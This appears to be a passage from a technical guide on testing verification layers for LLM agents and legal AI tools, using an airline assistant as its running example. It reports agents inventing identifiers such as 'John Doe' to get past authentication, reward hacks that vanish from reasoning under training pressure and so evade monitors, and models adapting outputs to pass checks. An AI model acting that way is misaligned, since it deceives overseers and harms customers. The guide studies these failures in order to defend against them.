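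For the airline, this means giving the assistant's tools a database account that cannot write to the policy text, the rules or the log. Bookings are harder to protect because the assistant's job includes changing them. Code can record the conversation in which each field last changed, and rely on a value set in the current conversation only if a gate approved the change. A free-text note on a booking should never count as a fact, because the model itself may have written a note saying that the customer confirmed.

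### Invented identifiers

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a finding by Sah and colleagues that on τ-bench, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. It attributes this to agents making up user identifiers and finding other unsafe routes after a refusal. Sah and colleagues' study supports the first explanation better than the second.

Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acted as agents in 2,970 conversations. In some, each proposed action went straight to the tools. In others, the same model also reviewed each action and could reject it, with or without access to the written policy. A script then searched the logs for violations, including the use of an identifier that the agent had made up or had not retrieved from the system. It found this violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations and 14.4% of its airline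 conversations. For GLM-4-9B, the shares were 45.9% and 68.9%. Read literally, the definition could also cover an order number that the customer typed, so these rates may overstate how often the agents invented identifiers.

In one example, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the tool accepted the call and the task earned full marks. The benchmark compares only the final database with the expected one, so the score does not depend on how the agent got past authentication.

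Reviewing the actions helped only slightly. With a reviewer that had the policy, 20.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks succeeded with a violation, compared with 21.2% without a reviewer. Yet Sah and colleagues also report that review intercepted 94.1% of the model's non-compliant proposals in retail. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the reviewer approved many of the identifiers that the script later flagged. They say that a reviewer working from text struggles to tell whether an identifier came from the system or the model.

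The John Doe conversation had no reviewer, so the agent was not getting round a refused action. After nearly 85% of refusals, agents failed to find a safe alternative and repeated themselves or stalled until the conversation reached its limit. Unsafe second attempts also occur, as when the airline agent resubmitted a forbidden cancellation. According to the survey, the finding about stalling rests on a single study and needs replication, and larger models may behave differently.

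Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, "strict grounding gates" that would reject any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. Applied literally, such a gate would also block the first lookup in every conversation, because no tool has returned anything yet. For that call, the gate has to accept a name and postcode from the customer's own messages. This would have stopped "John Doe", but without a login, a customer could still type somebody else's details and pass the check.

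### Error, selection or pursuit

The same kind of error can pass the checks for three different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose the airline's reviewers notice that promises without citations have become common in the drafts that pass.

The simplest explanation is that these are ordinary errors, which the model would make even without the layer and which the checks happen not to cover. The airline can test this by sending the same requests to the model with the layer switched off. If uncited promises are as common among all those drafts as among the drafts that now reach customers, ordinary error is enough to explain them, and the remedy is to add a check that covers them.

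Selection can also produce wrong outputs that pass the checks, even if the model isn't trying to pass them. A layer that retries until a draft passes favours drafts whose errors the checks miss. Developers do the same when they keep the prompt version with the fewest flags or train the model on drafts that passed. Evidence of selection would be an error that becomes more common with each retry, prompt version or round of training, but no more common in first drafts from the original set-up. The developer then has to change what they select for, because if they only add a check, selection will favour errors that the new check also misses.

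A model may also use what it has learned about a check to try to pass it. Showing this requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only the information about the check. For example, one group of prompts could mention a quotation check and another a limit on amounts. If the model drops its quotation marks only in the first group and changes its amounts only in the second, it is adapting to the check. An action whose only purpose is to pass the check, such as editing a booking to match a certificate, would also be strong evidence. If the experiment shows that the model is trying to pass the checks, limiting its access to them and their data becomes much more urgent.

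A striking log entry is not enough to decide between these causes. Sah and colleagues describe the John Doe call as a deliberate-looking "functional bypass" of the procedure. But the call supplied a first name, a last name and a postcode, and a model without those details may fill the fields with placeholders, as models do with required fields in a schema. Running the same conversation without the authentication rule would help to distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that still wrote "John Doe" could not be doing so to get through authentication.

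It is no easier to infer intent from text a person wrote. Will ordered the Delaware lawyer to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements, and whether he had read the decisions by then. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The court said he had shown a lack of care by not verifying the brief, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

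### Training against a check

Training on a check's verdicts selects more strongly than retrying, because it changes the model. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyses a related effect in a run where training also acted on the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. A "hack" here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly.

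| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the solution features track the number of hacks, hacking rose by about a quarter in this run, and the hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any production model.

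The result concerns written reasoning, so it applies to output checks only by analogy. An invalid marker such as [7] can indicate an invented fact, much as an open mention in the model's reasoning can indicate a hack. If a developer penalises invalid markers during training, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by citing properly or by leaving the marker out. The analogy is imperfect because a missing citation is easier to notice than an unmentioned hack. Code can count uncited sentences, whereas Google had to examine the solutions themselves.

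A developer could measure the effect of training on an output check's results by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and including those results in the reward for only one. People who don't know which copy wrote which answer would judge the answers for accuracy. If the copy trained with the check passes it more often but is no more accurate, the training has taught it to satisfy the check.

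### Audits that stay out of training

That comparison depends on a measure of accuracy that the training did not use, and a working layer needs one too. The airline can set aside some checks and human reviews as an audit, whose results never reach the model, the training data or the people who choose between prompts. An audit check can still block a harmful draft if the reason for the block stays in the audit's log. The model then gets less help with its next attempt, so the airline should not set aside checks whose explanations help the agent recover.

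If the pass rate on the ordinary checks rises but the audit finds as many errors as before, the outputs have not improved. Once someone rewrites a prompt in response to an audit, the next comparison needs new questions, because the prompt is now partly fitted to the old ones.

Between audits, a falling flag rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. The airline should read it together with the number of citations, as in these invented figures for two months with equally many factual claims:

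| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims with a citation | 1,500 | 900 |
| Invalid markers | 60 | 36 |
| Invalid markers per 100 citations | 4 | 4 |

The number of flags fell by 40% because the model made fewer citations. Each citation was as likely to be invalid as before, and the number of claims without a source rose to 1,100 in June, up from 500. Besides flags, the airline should therefore track the share of claims with a citation, the share of those citations that are quotations, and the length of free-text fields.

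The number of flags can also fall because the model has improved, customers are asking easier questions or a check has stopped working. Since a deterministic check returns the same result for the same inputs, staff can rerun it on drafts that it flagged in January, using the passages and data saved at the time. If it no longer flags them, the check is at fault. If it still does, the drafts have changed, and someone has to read a sample of the new ones to find out whether they are more accurate or only harder to check.

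## Testing a verification layer before relying on it

An audit finds faults in a layer that customers already use. The airline can find many of them before launch in six steps:

1. Write down the guarantee, its assumptions and what it leaves out.
2. Plant known faults of each type, and count how many the layer catches.
3. Run outputs that people have confirmed to be good, and count how many the layer stops.
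4. Have people label a random sample of the outputs that passed.
5. Cut off the data sources and send malformed input.
6. Repeat the tests after any change of model, prompt, rules, schema or data.

Testing starts with the guarantee because it determines what counts as a failure. The airline could guarantee that every displayed marker points to a supplied passage, that every displayed quotation occurs in the passage it cites, and that the assistant never cancels a booking with a flown segment. This guarantee does not cover whether a passage supports a claim.

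### Planting faults

To plant a fault, the tester takes a good draft, changes one thing and sends it through the layer. Liu and colleagues tested checkers of legal citations in this way. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted faults in half of them. They also added 300 case summaries by language models. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, caught 84.4% of all the faults, but its success depended on the type:

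| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Changed the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value | Over 80% |
| Mismatched case name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
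| Misstated holding | Changed what the court had decided | 83.2% |

The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of faults. With these figures, a test set with nine misquotations for every wrong page would give a rate of 91%, and the reverse mix would give 57%. A test also gives no detection rate for a type of fault that nobody planted. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points the client did not need to give up. A checker could catch every planted citation error and still miss all of these concessions. Liu and colleagues warn that even their results for the planted types may not apply to the errors in real filings.

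For a deterministic check, the variety of test drafts matters more than how many there are. Fifty drafts with the marker [7] test the same few lines of code fifty times. Adding one draft with [2, 7] and another with [2–7] tests how the check handles lists and ranges.

### Testing the rules themselves

Ravindran and Deochake report that their rules gave the correct verdict in all 20 of their scenarios, but caution that this does not prove the rules are complete. They designed the scenarios together with the rules, so any situation they overlooked would be missing from both. Determinism doesn't help, because a gate that lacks a rule makes the same mistake every time. They recommend adding rule-coverage tests, mutation tests and scenarios written by independent authors.

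A rule-coverage test records which rules the test cases reach. The airline's cancellation gate can end in seven places, and the two bookings used to explain it, R4821 and R5077, reach only two of them. The tester needs at least five more cases to cover the rest.

In a mutation test, somebody deliberately damages a rule and reruns the test cases. If they all still pass, the tests are too weak to notice the damage. Here are four mutations of the cancellation gate:

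| Mutation | Do R4821 and R5077 expose it? | Case that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| "Any segment flown" becomes "all segments flown" | Yes, because the gate now allows the cancellation of R4821 | R4821 |
| 24 hours becomes 48 hours | No | An economy booking 30 hours old, with no other ground for cancelling |
| The business-class line disappears | No | A business-class booking that is a week old |
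| The insurance line disappears | No | An insured economy booking that is a week old |

The last case exposes the mutation only if the test compares the gate's message as well as its verdict. The damaged gate still rejects the call, but it sends the customer a message that no ground applies instead of transferring the case.

Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of actions from a policy, which worked like a mutation test. Without those rules, one version of the policy still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only four of the eight multi-step ones. A test set of only single calls would not have revealed the missing rules.

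Coverage and mutation tests both start from the existing code, so they can't find rules missing from it. To find those, the airline needs scenarios written by people who have read the policy but not the code. One scenario might involve a customer who accepted a replacement after the airline cancelled a flight and now wants to cancel the whole trip. The gate would find the old cancelled segment in the booking and allow the customer to cancel. The policy does not settle whether it should, so the airline has to decide.

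### Running good outputs

The known-good set should include unusual but legitimate requests. The tester should count false refusals separately for each check, since the baggage gate described earlier was almost always wrong even though its set of gates did well overall. The tester should also confirm that the known-good outputs are in fact good. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten citation errors that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, and a tester who trusted those briefs would have counted the agent's correct flags as false alarms.

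### How many passed outputs to read

Planted faults cannot show how often the layer lets through errors that nobody thought of. To estimate this, people have to read a random sample of the outputs that passed.

Suppose they read 300 and find no escapes. If the true escape rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

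*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The layer could therefore still let through almost one wrong answer in 100. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the airline needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

outputs without a single escape. At five minutes each, that is about 250 hours of reading. A handy approximation for the limit is 3/*n*. Each escape that the readers find raises the requirement:

| Escapes found | Upper limit from 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
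|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 6,290 |

The limit applies to all the outputs together, not to each kind. If only 30 of the 300 answers concern refunds and all 30 are right, the upper limit for refund answers is 9.5%. The airline should therefore draw a separate, larger sample of the answers where an error would cost the most.

The calculation also assumes that readers notice every error. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.2%. The sample must be random too. Errors tend to repeat within a conversation, so 300 answers from 30 conversations provide less information than 300 from separate conversations.

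### Breaking the layer and testing it again

In the fifth step, the tester disconnects the booking database, lets an access key expire, delays a reply until it times out and sends a truncated record. In each case, the layer should log "error" and take the action the developer chose for that check. The tester should also confirm that the transfer to a human agent still works.

The last step is easy to neglect when only the data change. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) tested an existence check on 400 answers to Ukrainian legal questions from four language models. The check looked up each cited statute in a database of citations from court decisions. With a May 2026 version of the database, it flagged 15% to 21% of citations, depending on the model. About ten weeks later, the database had grown from roughly 22,000 statute entries to 317,000. The same check on the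 same answers then flagged only 0.1% to 1.1%, and the models' ranking changed.

All 54 distinct citations that the check had flagged with the small database were real. A company that chose its model from the first results would have based its choice on gaps in the database. Ovcharov could not rerun the first test because a routine update had overwritten the old data. The airline should therefore save a copy of the data with each set of results.

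Which tests to run depends on what changed. If the data changes, the airline can rerun the checks on saved drafts. If the model changes, the checks still give the same verdicts on the planted faults because their code is the same, but people have to read a new sample of passed outputs because the new model makes different mistakes. If the rules change, the airline should replay recorded conversations and repeat the coverage and mutation tests.

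### A one-page report

The results fit on one page, headed by the guarantee, the date and the versions of the model, rules and data. This example compares two versions of the airline assistant, with invented figures:

| Line | What the airline counts | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural validity | Drafts with a record that fits the schema | 96% | 100% |
| Source existence | Markers in drafts that point to a supplied passage | 97% | 100% |
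| Quotation match | Quotations in drafts that occur in the cited passage | 95% | 100% |
| Support | Sampled claims that the cited passage establishes | 188 of 200 (94%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Refused calls | Planted forbidden calls that the gates refused | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False refusals | Legitimate calls that the gates refused | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Withheld answers | Requests that received no answer | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
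| Escapes | Wrong answers among 300 that passed | 3 (1%; upper limit 2.6%) | 12 (4%; upper limit 6.4%) |

The first three lines describe drafts, because released answers pass those checks by definition. These lines measure how much work the model leaves to the layer.

A single average score would hide version 2's failures. With the last three lines reversed so that higher is better, the average of all eight is 95% for version 1 and 96% for version 2, even though version 2 lets one forbidden call in five go ahead and releases four times as many wrong answers. In this example, the developers had added a tool for merging bookings but forgotten to write a gate for it, and better formatting and fewer refusals outweighed that failure in the average. The airline should instead set a limit for each line and hold back any version that breaks one.

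### A guarantee tested from outside

In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research advertised AI tools built on retrieval. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested these claims.

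The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no source. A separate grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48.

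Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often but gave incomplete answers to 62%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on a third. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database.

Many of these errors would pass an existence check. In a separate example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, and it named a real case decided by another judge. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the product was removing citations to overruled cases but keeping the statements based on them, which would hide the source from a lawyer.

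The vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also said that its promise covered only linked citations, because it could not validate citations without links. Read this way, the company guarantees that the linked citations exist. That guarantee may well have held throughout the study, but it does not cover whether the answer is right.

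The first version of Stanford's study covered only Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times. Critics objected to the omission, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) recounts. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool. It hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also answered accurately about twice as often. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests, "based on how our customers use it", showed about 90% accuracy, and suggested that the study had included questions customers rarely ask.

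The objection is reasonable, since a different mix of questions can change an error rate considerably. But accuracy was highest on the questions with false premises, which might look like traps, and hallucinations were also common on ordinary research questions. The company's reply called for independent testing but included no questions or grades that an outsider could check.

### Where legal tools stand now

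The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are now out of date, and later evaluations cover their successors only partly. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. When the products gave an answer, they scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. They scored 74% to 78% overall, a measure that also covered sources and presentation, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

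Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores therefore cannot represent the market, because vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test the market leaders. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states and compared the answers with a survey by government lawyers:

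| Tool | Accuracy | Share of true "yes" answers found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |

The two tools had similar accuracy scores, but Westlaw AI produced far too many false positives, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. A lawyer using Westlaw AI would have to discard many false leads, and one using Lexis+ AI would have to search for the missing laws. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

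The reference answers also contained errors. Afane and colleagues tested a third tool, STARA, which some of them had helped to build. Of its 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors as thoroughly, so only the uncorrected scores allow a fair comparison.

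Errors from such tools still reach courts. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that errors occur but give no error rate, because nobody knows how many correct briefs the tools helped to write.

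General models have improved in the meantime. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* with 88.6%. But most LegalBench tasks supply the legal text in the prompt, so the score does not measure how well a product finds the right law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast. None of these evaluations shows how often the leading research products of late 2026 are wrong.

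### Questions for a buyer or auditor

A buyer who hears that a product guarantees correct answers can ask the vendor:

1. What is the exact wording of the guarantee, and what counts as an error? Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, writing for Thomson Reuters, notes that people often define "hallucination" narrowly as fabrication, which is only one type of error.
2. Which outputs does the guarantee leave out, such as citations without a link or sentences without a citation?
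3. Which data does each check use, and how complete and recent are they?
4. Which types of fault did the testers plant, and what share of each type did the product catch?
5. Who wrote the test cases and the reference answers, and had they seen the rules?
6. How many passed outputs did people read, how did they choose them, and how many were wrong?
7. How many good answers and legitimate actions did the product block?
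8. What does the product do when a check cannot run?
9. Which version did the tests cover, and what has the vendor changed since?
10. May the buyer test the product with its own questions and publish the results? If the vendor refuses, the buyer should ask to see every test the vendor has run, including those it did not publish.
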